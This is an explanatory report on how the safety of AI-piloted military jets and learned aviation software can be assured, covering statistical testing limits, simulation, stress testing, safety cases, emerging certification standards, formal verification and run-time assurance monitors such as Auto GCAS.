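*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test software to the very low failure rates expected of airliners. It considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which has a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. A team running ten copies day and night could expect to wait 114,155 years for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

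Fixing bugs during testing improves software, but reaching the target reliability this way can take far too long. Reliability growth models use the times between failures to predict the corrected program's reliability. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to data from six programs in an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If this improvement continued at the same pace, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

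Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini saw this in a command and control system, where total testing time increased almost twelvefold while the estimated mean time to failure increased slightly less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

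Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how much a period of perfect operation should reassure someone who starts with no opinion about the software. Assume a constant failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 perfect hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half, and the chance of a million is about 1 in 1,000.

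The requirement that prompted these papers is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that, for a fleet of 1,000 airliners over 30 years, this still means about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure. An airliner also has many critical systems, each with its own chance of failing.

Neither paper shows that testing is useless for every safety target. Butler and Finelli define "ultrareliability" as a failure rate below one per 10 million hours. One loss per 100,000 hours falls in their "moderate" range, where testing is possible but slow. For a fleet of uncrewed jets, the practical obstacles are that testing requires the ten years of flying and that the software changes during that time.

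Some safety standards have dealt with the problem by not relying on a measured failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini quote civil aviation's software guidance, which set no numerical requirements for software errors because the available methods did not inspire enough confidence. It asked instead for good development practice and documentation, which Littlewood and Strigini considered much too weak to show that the software met the underlying target. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes a different compromise in the industrial standard IEC 61508, which highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability.

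### Millions of hours in a simulator

A simulator can run far more flights than any fleet. If an AI pilot completes 3 million simulated flights without a crash, the rule of three puts its crash rate in the simulator below one in a million flights, with 95% confidence. The same limit applies to real flights only if the simulator reproduces every condition that affects the crash rate.

Littlewood and Strigini discuss a cautious way to handle assumptions like this one, which is to estimate how often the assumption is false and count every such case as a failure. For a single flight, this gives

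P(crash) ≤ P(crash in conditions the simulator reproduces) + P(conditions it does not reproduce)

Simulated flights can show that the AI pilot is very unlikely to fail in conditions the simulator includes. But if the simulator leaves out something important on one real flight in 1,000, the upper limit on the failure rate stays at about one in 1,000, no matter how many more simulated flights the team runs. This limit is pessimistic, because an aircraft will often survive a gust or a sensor fault that its simulator did not include. To get a more accurate figure, the team would need evidence about how the AI pilot behaves in those conditions.

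Estimating how often simulations differ from flight in important ways takes real flights. If a team compared 300 representative flights with their simulations and found no important difference, the rule of three would put the rate of such differences below 1 per cent, with about 95 per cent confidence. In the first 12 X-62A flights with AI agents, DARPA found "some differences" from simulation. Simulation can supply a great deal of evidence about known conditions, but the number of real flights limits how far anyone can rely on it.

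Comparisons between two systems can be more trustworthy than absolute rates. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) cites simulations of ACAS X, software that warns airline pilots of a collision and tells them to climb or descend. In about 75 million simulated encounters, a version of ACAS X reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by 17 per cent compared with the older system, TCAS. If the simulator exaggerates the danger by the same factor for both systems, the percentage still holds. The figure would be misleading if the simulator left out something that affects one system more than the other.

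### Searching for failures

Most randomly simulated flights are uneventful. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee and colleagues developed, uses a learning algorithm to search for failures by controlling the system's surroundings. The algorithm's reward favours events that are more likely in real flight.

For collision-avoidance software, the algorithm mainly chooses how the pilots fly when they are not following an instruction from the software. At the end of each simulated encounter it receives a large bonus if the aircraft nearly collided, or a penalty equal to the distance by which they missed. The total reward is

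(bonus, or −miss distance) + Σ log p(x_t)

where x_t is the choice at step t and p(x_t) is how likely real pilots would be to make it. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the sum measures how likely the whole sequence is. Without this term, the algorithm could simply steer one aircraft into the other at the last moment, a failure that no software could prevent and that designers would learn little from.

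Testers can run the search without knowing how the software works inside. Lee and colleagues tested ACAS X prototypes as compiled programs whose internal state they could not see. The same approach would work for a neural network.

A search of 100 two-aircraft encounters found 18 in which the aircraft nearly collided, coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. In one, the software issued an instruction to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second reaction time. The pilot therefore began climbing from below the other aircraft, towards it. The software reversed the instruction too late, and the near collision came 36 seconds into the encounter.

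The 18 per cent is the share of encounters in which an algorithm trying to cause a near collision succeeded, so it is not an estimate of collision risk. In nearly 6 million encounters simulated without such an algorithm, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of about 1 in 5,700. The two figures are only loosely comparable because the versions differed, but the second gives an idea of how many random runs a tester might need to find one failure.

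Some failures depended on flaws in the simulation. In several encounters, a pilot flying level suddenly climbed or dived towards another aircraft. Real pilots would be less likely to do this because ACAS X issues traffic alerts in advance, which the simulator left out. The simulation could also have missed failures because its sensors had no noise and every pilot obeyed every instruction after a fixed delay.

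A variant of the method runs two systems side by side and searches for situations where only one fails. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS. After retraining an AI pilot, a team could use it to look for situations that the previous version handled safely but the new one does not. This would be a better use of simulator time than repeating thousands of easy flights.

Searching finds faults better than random testing does, but it is a poor way to show that none remain. In the other 82 encounters, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near collision was impossible or the algorithm had failed to find one. The rule of three does not help because it requires trials drawn at random from the conditions of use, and a search, by design, does not sample that way. An unsuccessful search is still some evidence that no faults remain if the same algorithm has found faults planted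 in similar software, but it does not provide a failure rate.

### Combining tests with earlier evidence

Flight tests are rarely the only evidence. Engineers may also know how similar aircraft have performed or have proofs about parts of the design. Analysts can use Bayesian statistics to combine this knowledge with test results. They express their initial opinion as a probability distribution over possible failure rates, called a prior, and then update it with the results.

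In a simple version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, the prior acts like b hours of earlier flight without a loss. After another t₀ loss-free hours, the 95 per cent upper limit on the loss rate becomes

3/(b + t₀)

Suppose an air force decides that its experience with older autopilots counts as 270,000 flight hours on a new one. It would then need only 30,000 hours on the new autopilot to claim fewer than one loss per 100,000 hours, and the hypothetical fleet of 150 could fly them in a year. But nine-tenths of the support for that claim would depend on its judgement that the older autopilots are relevant.

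In a more extreme example from Littlewood and Strigini, an analyst who has tested software for 1,000 hours can claim that it will probably run for a million hours only if they essentially believed this before testing started.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that when no failures have occurred, it is better to state what one knows than to pretend to know nothing. Analysts who set aside earlier knowledge must still choose among several mathematical ways to represent ignorance, and these can lead to different advice. One gives the usual limit of 3/t₀. Another common one, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 1.9/t₀, which would reduce the required 300,000 hours to about 192,000 without any new evidence about the aircraft.

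Planners can also be too cautious. After the hypothetical fleet has flown 30,000 hours without a loss, the upper limit on its loss rate is one per 10,000 hours. A planner who treated this limit as the expected rate would buy three replacement jets a year.

The Bayesian approach is most useful for making a judgement explicit so that others can challenge it. An air force that believes an old record counts as 270,000 hours has to state and defend that number. Systems similar to a learned AI pilot do not yet have a long service record that could support a large number.

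### Accepting the loss of aircraft with nobody on board

An air force may accept a much higher loss rate for aircraft with no pilot on board. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because sophisticated technology can protect against an enemy even though it is more likely to fail. Supporting a claim of fewer than one loss per 1,000 hours takes only 3,000 loss-free hours, which the fleet of 150 could fly in five weeks.

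This is a good answer for the aircraft themselves, though whether the losses are affordable depends on the aircraft's price. At one loss per 1,000 hours, a fleet flying 30,000 hours a year could lose 30 aircraft annually. The answer is less satisfactory for people nearby. If one crash in 50 killed or injured someone on the ground or in another aircraft, that fleet would have a crash with casualties about every 20 months.

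Keeping the jets over an empty range would greatly reduce the share of crashes that hurt anyone, and the air force could do this without knowing much more about the software. It cannot keep jets away from people when they fly in formation with crewed fighters, where a collision may kill the pilot they are meant to protect.

Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the rest of the system so that safety does not depend on extremely reliable software. They cite British nuclear guidelines that barred designers from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed a lower failure rate also needed separate safety mechanisms. An uncrewed jet could likewise have a separate collision-avoidance system. If the AI pilot creates a collision course once in 1,000 hours and the separate system misses one in 100 of these, a collision will happen about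 once in 100,000 hours. Tests can feasibly measure both rates, but the second must be measured in situations that the AI pilot creates, because the separate system may perform worse in them than in test situations chosen by its designers.

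## How a safety case is made for learned software

A safety case brings hazard analyses, simulations and flight tests together in a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain made operators of offshore oil platforms write them after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, and its armed forces use them for aircraft. A safety case has four parts:

- The claim is what its writers want readers to accept, such as a limit on how often a jet will fly too close to another aircraft.
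- The evidence is what they have measured, analysed or proved.
- The argument explains why that evidence supports the claim.
- The assumptions are what they have taken to be true without showing it.

### A short case for a manoeuvre policy

Suppose an uncrewed jet patrols airspace that it shares with crewed fighters, and a learned policy chooses its manoeuvres. Its developers want to claim that the policy will not command a collision. As it stands, nobody could test that claim, because it gives no distance, no rate and no operating envelope. A more exact version might be:

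*Within the cleared operating envelope, the policy will command a manoeuvre that would bring the jet within 500 feet of another aircraft in fewer than one encounter in 100,000.*

An encounter begins when another aircraft comes within two miles. The developers support the claim with four smaller ones:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The jet knows where other aircraft are to within 100 feet | Sensor trials against aircraft whose positions the team recorded | Nobody is jamming or faking the signals |
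| The policy stays 500 feet clear in simulation | 3 million random encounters without a breach, and a search for failures | The random encounters occur in realistic proportions |
| Real encounters go the way simulated ones do | 600 flown encounters, each compared with its simulation | The 600 are typical of service |
| The network on the jet is the one the team tested | Version records, and the same inputs run on the flight computer | Maintainers never load another version |

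The safety case has four supporting claims: the jet detects other aircraft accurately, it stays clear of them in simulation, real encounters resemble the simulated ones, and the jet carries the same network that was used in simulation. If all four are true, it follows that the jet will stay clear of other aircraft in service, so the strength of the case depends on how well each claim is supported.

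The evidence is weakest for the claim that real encounters go the way simulated ones do. By the rule of three, 3 million simulated encounters without a breach put the breach rate in the simulator below one in a million. But 600 flown encounters without an important difference from simulation only show that such differences occur in fewer than about one encounter in 200. If any of those differences could lead to a breach, the whole case supports a limit of roughly one in 200, which is 500 times weaker than the claimed limit of one in 100,000. The developers could fly 300,000 encounters, make a weaker claim, restrict the envelope or add a safeguard that does not depend on the policy.

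The claim covers only what the policy commands. The jet could still hit another aircraft because its autopilot mishandled a turn, or because the other pilot turned into its path. A safety case for the whole aircraft would need separate claims about the autopilot and the other pilot's behavior.

### What conventional assurance relies on

Civil aviation regulators mostly rely on close examination of how engineers developed the software, rather than on a measured failure rate. This approach is called development assurance. In a joint report, the European and American regulators, EASA and FAA, call it the common methodology for certifying complex aircraft systems.

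The safety case relies mainly on three documents. ARP4761A sets out methods for safety assessment, including functional hazard assessments and fault trees. ARP4754B covers the development of the aircraft and its systems. According to its publisher, the engineering body SAE International, this includes validating the requirements and verifying that the design meets them. DO-178C covers the software.

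The landing jet with the camera shows how they fit together. The safety assessment finds that a late flare could destroy the jet. Under ARP4754B, the landing software therefore gets the highest of five assurance levels, level A, for failures that could be catastrophic. Level E is for failures with no effect on safety. The system's designers then write a requirement: start the flare when the height is below 40 feet, unless the monitor has ordered a climb. A programmer turns it into code:

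```
if height < 40 and not climb_ordered:
    start_flare()
```

DO-178C requires engineers to trace every requirement to code and all code back to a requirement. Code with no requirement behind it might do something nobody asked for.

Engineers write the tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both ways. At level A, they must show that each condition can change the result by itself. For the flare, three tests are enough:

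| Height | Climb ordered? | Flare starts? |
|---|---|---|
| 35 feet | No | Yes |
| 45 feet | No | No |
| 35 feet | Yes | No |

The first two rows differ only in height, and the first and last differ only in the climb order, so the tests show that each condition changes the result on its own. If the team had forgotten the last test, the coverage figures would have shown the gap. Engineers also check how software responds to failed equipment, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data, as Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains.

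All this gives reviewers good reason to believe that the software does what its requirements describe and nothing else.

### What happens when the behaviour is in the weights

The flare code needs an accurate height to work well. When a neural network estimates that height from a camera image, engineers can still follow every step of DO-178C for the code that runs the network, but they no longer learn much about the network's behaviour by doing so.

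| Objective | For the flare code | For the height network |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements describe the behaviour | "Flare below 40 feet" settles what the code should do | "Give the height to within 5 feet" leaves the training images to settle how |
| Code traces to requirements | Each line has a purpose that a reviewer can name | No single weight has one |
| Reviewers can read the code | They can see that it compares the height with 40 | They can see that it multiplies and adds correctly |
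| Tests follow from requirements | Heights just above and below 40 are the ones to try | Nobody knows where the network's behaviour changes |
| Tests cover the code | Three tests show that each condition works | One image can run all of it |
| The program behaves the same on the aircraft | Engineers test it on the flight computer | They must also show that converting the network did not change its answers |

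The most striking loss is coverage as a measure of how thoroughly software has been tested. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100 per cent coverage. A team could run the network on one photograph of a dry runway at noon and report full coverage without having tested it on a wet one.

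The last row matters because engineers usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on smaller ones in the aircraft. Even changing the graphics processor altered the results of some dogfights run by Pope and colleagues.

Similar gaps exist at the level of the whole system. A framework document in GlobalSpec's catalogue lists neural networks among the technologies that ARP4754's techniques do not adequately address, and STPA among the useful methods that the standard does not adequately cover. Even for ordinary systems the standard needs some interpretation, and in June 2026 SAE issued an *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) to help companies apply it.

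### The replacements and their status

SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. It began with a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), and has since been writing a standard for learned components (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE). The new standard is meant to cover the learned part of a system and the data processing around it, while existing standards would still apply to the rest.

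SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a first issue that covers only supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples labeled with the right answers, and only for components up to assurance level C. The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee hoped to publish in June 2026, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December. The same page gives June 2027 as the target for a report on what reinforcement learning would require.

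The committee's slides describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This is reasonable only while the test data match the conditions of use. If the landing jet moved to a wetter base, the test data would no longer match.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems by their authority. Level 1 AI assists people, Level 2 AI works with them under their oversight, and Level 3 AI may act with little or no real-time human intervention. In 2024 EASA published guidance for the first two levels, which it described as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance. It first proposed regulations in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, applying the general rules to particular kinds of aviation, would follow in 2026. As of September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the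 Cockpit*, EASA had not yet issued the second proposal or responded to comments on the first.

EASA (2026) extended its guidance to reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems in June, in a draft open for comment until August. This is the first EASA document to cover anything much like an AI pilot. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA does not expect to approve Level 2 systems, or Level 3 systems that a person can override, before 2035.

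The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. Its 2024 roadmap, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. The first approvals are for learned AI in less critical functions. In one of the first projects, Collins Aerospace submitted a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to airline pilots. The function is classed as level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would show compliance. Collins also supplies mission autonomy for the YFQ-42A, but the agreement on altitude advice gives little guidance for judging software that steers a jet.

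The University of York's AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), published by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues in 2021, is a method for building the safety argument for a learned component. It has six stages: setting the scope, deriving safety requirements for the component, gathering data, training the model, verifying it and installing it. Each stage produces part of the safety case, so a reviewer can see, for example, why the developers thought their images covered a wide enough range of weather.

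The four differ in how much they specify:

| | Data | Training | Operating envelope | Learning in service? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARP6983 / ED-324 draft | Must meet quality requirements derived from those of the system | Supervised, before deployment | Defined for the learned part | No |
| EASA guidance and proposal | Must represent real conditions, with independent training and test sets | Before deployment, with a record of how each version came about | Stated in advance and used to judge the data | No, only controlled updates |
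| FAA roadmap | Agreed by project: Collins described its sources and preparation | Agreed by project: Collins described its tools and settings | Agreed by project: Collins described the conditions of use | Not in the first approvals |
| AMLAS | Must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Developers justify their choice of model | Described at the start, along with the system | Outside its scope, which is mainly offline supervised learning |

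EASA links the data to the envelope most explicitly. Developers first state the conditions in which the network must work, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that this statement then guides which data they select, collect and prepare. If the stated conditions include rain at dusk, an assessor can ask how many images show it. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also suggests asking whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the developers will detect declining performance after deployment. EASA says its research project MLEAP looked for concrete ways to meet the new objectives, because a demand for "representative" data is hard to enforce if nobody can measure how representative the data are.

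Military authorities decide which of their aircraft may fly, and civil rules do not bind them. Those rules are still a useful guide to what specialists believe they can assure. Most AI pilots fall outside that range because they learn by reinforcement, which the first issue of ARP6983 leaves out, and because their errors can kill people, which normally calls for assurance level A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not initially accept learned components at either level.

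An independent safeguard may offer a way round the limit on levels. ARP4754B allows a component to have a lower level than its function if an independent component protects against its errors, so a level C network might be acceptable beside a conventional level A safeguard. However, EASA does not lower the level merely because a network is part of a larger system.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), which adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning, comes closest to a worked method for such components. The adapted process is iterative, and the paper's example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without a collision. The claim resembles the one for the patrol jet, but a jet, unlike a wheeled vehicle, cannot stop when the right action is uncertain.

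### Proving a property of a network

A test checks one input at a time, but formal verification uses mathematics to check every input in a range at once. It is possible because many networks are built from a simple operation, max(0, x), which outputs x if x is positive and zero otherwise. Take a "network" with two such units:

y = max(0, 2x − 1) + max(0, 1 − x)

Suppose engineers need to know that y never exceeds 1 when x is between 0 and 1. They can prove this for all of the infinitely many values of x by checking two cases. If x is below 0.5, the first unit outputs zero, so y = 1 − x, which is at most 1. If x is 0.5 or more, y = (2x − 1) + (1 − x) = x, which is also at most 1.

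Each extra unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to avoid checking most of them. Its program searches for an input that would break the property, and considers a unit's on and off cases separately only when it has to. If the search ends without finding such an input, none exists and the property is proved.

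One test case was ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. ACAS Xu recommends turns using a table that took up about 2 gigabytes. To save memory, researchers had trained 45 small networks of 300 units each to imitate the table. Each network received the other aircraft's distance, direction and relative heading, along with both aircraft's speeds, and scored five options: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to either side.

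Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, one of which was that a network should recommend a strong right turn when another aircraft was close and approaching from the left. Reluplex proved this for one of the 45 networks. The proof covered distances of 250 to 400 feet, directions 11 to 23 degrees to the left, a range of speeds, and a span of less than a third of a degree in the other aircraft's heading. Nobody could establish this by testing, even over such a small region, because the region contains infinitely many situations.

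Reluplex also found a fault in one network. When the other aircraft was far above or below and the last advice had been a weak left turn, the network should have recommended either no turn or another weak left, but in at least one case it recommended something else. Other checks ran out of time without an answer.

Verification tools have improved greatly since 2017. The leading entries in an annual competition now solve nearly all the ACAS Xu problems within a limit of about two minutes each. The competition has also included an image classifier with about 138 million weights, but the test there is usually whether the classifier's answer stays the same when the pixels of one particular picture change slightly, a much narrower question than whether a jet can land in the rain.

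Larger networks are harder to verify. Each lower network in Pope and colleagues' dogfighting agent had about 40 times as many units as an ACAS Xu network, and a useful property would have to cover a large part of the sky. To verify a network that uses camera images, engineers also need a mathematical description of the inputs, and no formula describes every possible image of a wet runway. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, the 2021 taxiing study, used a second network to generate the images. The resulting proof covers every image that the second network can produce, but a real camera may record others.

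Standards bodies are moving toward accepting such proofs. EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025) introduces the use of formal methods in ED-324, and EASA is considering them as a way to show compliance.

### From a safe answer to a safe aircraft

The ACAS Xu properties concern one recommendation at a time. Proving them does not rule out a collision, because a collision can result from a series of recommendations that each looked sensible when the network made it.

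Bak and Tran (2022) examined the whole sequence in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*. They worked backwards from collisions to see whether the aircraft could have started from a safe distance. They assumed conditions that favoured the networks, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed every instruction at once and another that only flew straight. Even so, following the advice led to a collision in some cases.

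These were early research networks, and their faults are not evidence about the ACAS Xu equipment that aircraft carry today. Researchers had spent five years proving properties of the networks, and many of those proofs were correct, but together the properties did not guarantee that the aircraft would not collide.

A proof about the complete sequence would still depend on a model of the aircraft, its sensors and the other pilot. It may also depend on exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that rounding errors could make a network break a property that a verification tool had proved.

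In the case for the patrol jet, formal verification could strengthen the claim that the policy stays clear in simulation. Instead of 3 million encounters without a breach, the developers might have a proof covering every encounter the simulator can represent. But it would not strengthen the claim that real encounters go the way simulated ones do, and the whole case would still support a limit of about one in 200.

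### Paperwork that confirms a belief

The main criticism of safety cases is that their writers usually believe the system is safe before they begin, and collect evidence that supports that belief. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argued this in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She recommended that analysts try to show how a system could be unsafe.

The best-known evidence for the criticism is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had finished the Nimrod's safety case only the year before.

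Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, investigated for the government. His *Nimrod Review* (2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for some 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. When BAE handed over its part, about 40 per cent of the hazards were still open and about 30 per cent were unclassified. The case included a fire hazard in the area where the fire probably started. It rated a fuel leak there as improbable, although the fleet's records showed that leaks were common.

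One bad safety case does not prove that the method is bad, and Haddon-Cave recommended improving it rather than abolishing it. He wanted shorter documents, written by people who knew the aircraft, and suggested calling them "risk cases" to remind readers of their purpose. The review is better evidence about the effect of a long clean record, which persuaded people that they already knew the aircraft was safe. Developers of an AI pilot that has won thousands of simulated fights could easily make the same mistake.

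Defenders of safety cases say someone independent should challenge them, but this achieves little unless the challengers have the time, the data and a reason to look for faults. The Nimrod case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which endorsed the work without having read BAE's reports, according to the review. Boeing created better conditions when it gave TaxiNet to the Berkeley researchers who exposed its failures.

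Another reply is to write the doubts into the argument. In a method called Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby ask the writers to record "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false or why the evidence might not support it. The writers must then answer each one or accept it openly as a remaining doubt. For the claim that real encounters go the way simulated ones do, the list for the patrol jet might begin:

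- All 600 flights took place in clear weather.
- The other pilots knew the test plan and flew predictably.
- The developers retrained the policy after the first 200 flights.

The developers could answer the doubt about weather by flying in cloud, or by approving the jet only for clear skies. They could ask some pilots to fly without seeing the plan. If they cannot show that the retrained policy behaves like the old one, they have to discard the first 200 flights. The upper limit on how often encounters differ from simulation then rises from one in 200 to about one in 133.

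A list of doubts can still become a formality if its writers include only the doubts they can answer, and like a hazard analysis, it omits whatever they did not think of. But an official who has to accept the risk can see from this list that the team never flew in cloud, which a bare claim of one in 100,000 would have hidden.

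## Automatic limits on what the AI can do

If the evidence for a learned policy is too weak to support a safety claim, developers can add a safeguard that does not depend on the policy. On an aircraft, this safeguard is often trusted software that checks the policy's commands in flight and overrides the dangerous ones. Engineers call this run-time assurance. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), an industry standard, presents it as an alternative to "design-time assurance", the examination of software before it flies.

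### From a proposed command to a safe one

Suppose a learned agent flies a jet and the hazard is the ground. Many times a second, the software goes through four steps:

1. The agent proposes a command, such as lowering the nose.
2. A monitor uses a model of the aircraft to predict where the jet would be a moment later if it followed the command.
3. The monitor predicts a recovery from that point, such as levelling the wings and pulling up, and checks whether the jet would clear the ground.
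4. If it would, the command goes through. If not, a switch replaces the command with the recovery, or a filter changes it to something safer.

The monitor has to predict a recovery because a jet can be beyond saving before it has broken any limit. For example, a jet diving steeply 200 metres above the ground may have no manoeuvre left that would prevent a crash. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) therefore distinguishes allowed states from the smaller set of safe states, in which the jet can still avoid ever leaving the allowed ones.

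The monitor checks the agent's commands but doesn't depend on how the agent chose them, so it works the same way for a human pilot, a hand-written program or a neural network. Hobbs and colleagues see this as a major benefit, because developers can retrain an agent without verifying the monitor again.

The monitor must be trustworthy. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, describes a draft of the standard's current edition, which gives the monitor, the switch and the recovery the same assurance level that the untrusted function would have needed. For a network whose errors could destroy a jet, that would normally be level A. Engineers still have to do the level A work, but they do it on code they can read instead of on the network.

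Developers must also check that, in all conditions in which the agent may fly, a monitor can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery would work. For example, a pull-up that works at 250 metres a second might stall the same jet at 80. If the monitor or the recovery is missing, the developers must add it or bar the jet from those conditions.

### Switching and filtering

The switching version, known as the Simplex architecture, pairs the complex controller with a simple, trusted one that takes over completely when the jet is about to leave the safe states. This is fairly easy to verify because the trusted parts are few and simple, but the change can be abrupt. The jet can also move back and forth at the limit, as the trusted controller brings it back inside and the complex controller pushes it out again. Designers can prevent this by keeping the trusted controller in control until the jet meets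 a separate condition, such as being on a path clear of the ground.

A filter changes the command only as much as safety requires. One common method uses a control barrier function, h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter accepts only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the agent proposed.

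Let h be the jet's height in metres above a minimum height, and let α be 0.1 per second. The jet may then descend at up to 100 metres a second when h is 1,000, but at only 10 metres a second when h is 100. If the agent commands a descent of 40 metres a second, the filter leaves the command alone in the first case and cuts it to 10 metres a second in the second. This version assumes that the jet can change its rate of descent instantly. For a real jet, h must also allow for the height lost while levelling out.

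| | Switch (Simplex) | Filter (control barrier function) |
|---|---|---|
| Near the limit | Recovery replaces the agent's command | Smallest change that keeps the jet safe |
| Effect on the flight | Abrupt | Gradual, and the jet can fly along the limit |
| What engineers must find | A recovery they trust, and the last moment to start it | A function h that always leaves a safe command within the aircraft's abilities |
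| Computing | Usually light | Heavier, often with an optimisation problem to solve at every step |

Both methods depend on a model of the aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues warn that if the real aircraft differs significantly from the model, the safety guarantee no longer holds. Engineers can design for a range of possible differences, but the monitor then has to intervene earlier.

### When to pull up

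A monitor that guards against hitting the ground has to know how much height a recovery takes. An approximate formula is

height needed = v sin γ × t + v²(1 − cos γ) / (g(n − 1))

Here v is the speed, γ is the dive angle, t is the delay before the pull-up takes effect, g is 9.81 m/s², and n is how many g the jet pulls. The first term is the height lost during the delay, and the second is the height lost during the pull-up.

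A jet diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres a second loses 125 metres of altitude during a one-second delay. A 5 g pull-up takes another 213 metres, so the jet needs about 340 metres in all. If only 3 g is available, the pull-up takes 427 metres and the total is about 550.

The formula assumes flat ground, level wings, constant speed and full g as soon as the delay ends. It also simplifies the effect of gravity during the pull-up, which errs on the safe side by overstating the height needed by about 4 metres at 5 g and 14 metres at 3 g. A jet would need more height over rising ground or if it had to roll upright first.

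Suppose the monitor's code is correct but its data about the jet are wrong. Its calculations use a 5 g pull-up, but damage or a heavy load limits the jet to 3 g. The monitor therefore doesn't command the pull-up until the jet is down to 340 metres, and the jet hits the ground while still descending at about 21 degrees.

Smaller errors matter too. If the jet is 10 per cent heavier than the monitor assumes, the lift that should give 5 g gives only about 4.5 g, and the recovery takes another 27 metres. Such mistakes can happen in a real programme, as they did when the YFQ-42A's autopilot miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity.

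### The record of Auto GCAS

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is run-time assurance for human pilots. It entered service on F-16s in 2014 and on the F-35 in 2019. According to AFRL, it uses GPS and a digital terrain database, and starts a recovery at the last instant. The F-16 always recovers by rolling its wings level and pulling 5 g.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the jet out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

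AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated official page, credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. It also attributes 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying into the ground, and says the system can prevent 98 per cent of these. The saves are strong evidence that the system works in service, but the 98 per cent figure is harder to check because the count of saves does not include equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway.

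The system cannot prevent every such accident. It is not supposed to act during landing or mid-air refuelling, if the jet is too slow or its nose is too high relative to the airflow, or if equipment it depends on has failed. Pilots can also switch it off. Asia Times reported that older F-16s with analogue flight controls did not have it for years.

In tests that ended in 2010, Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 560 recoveries in conditions like those of the tests.

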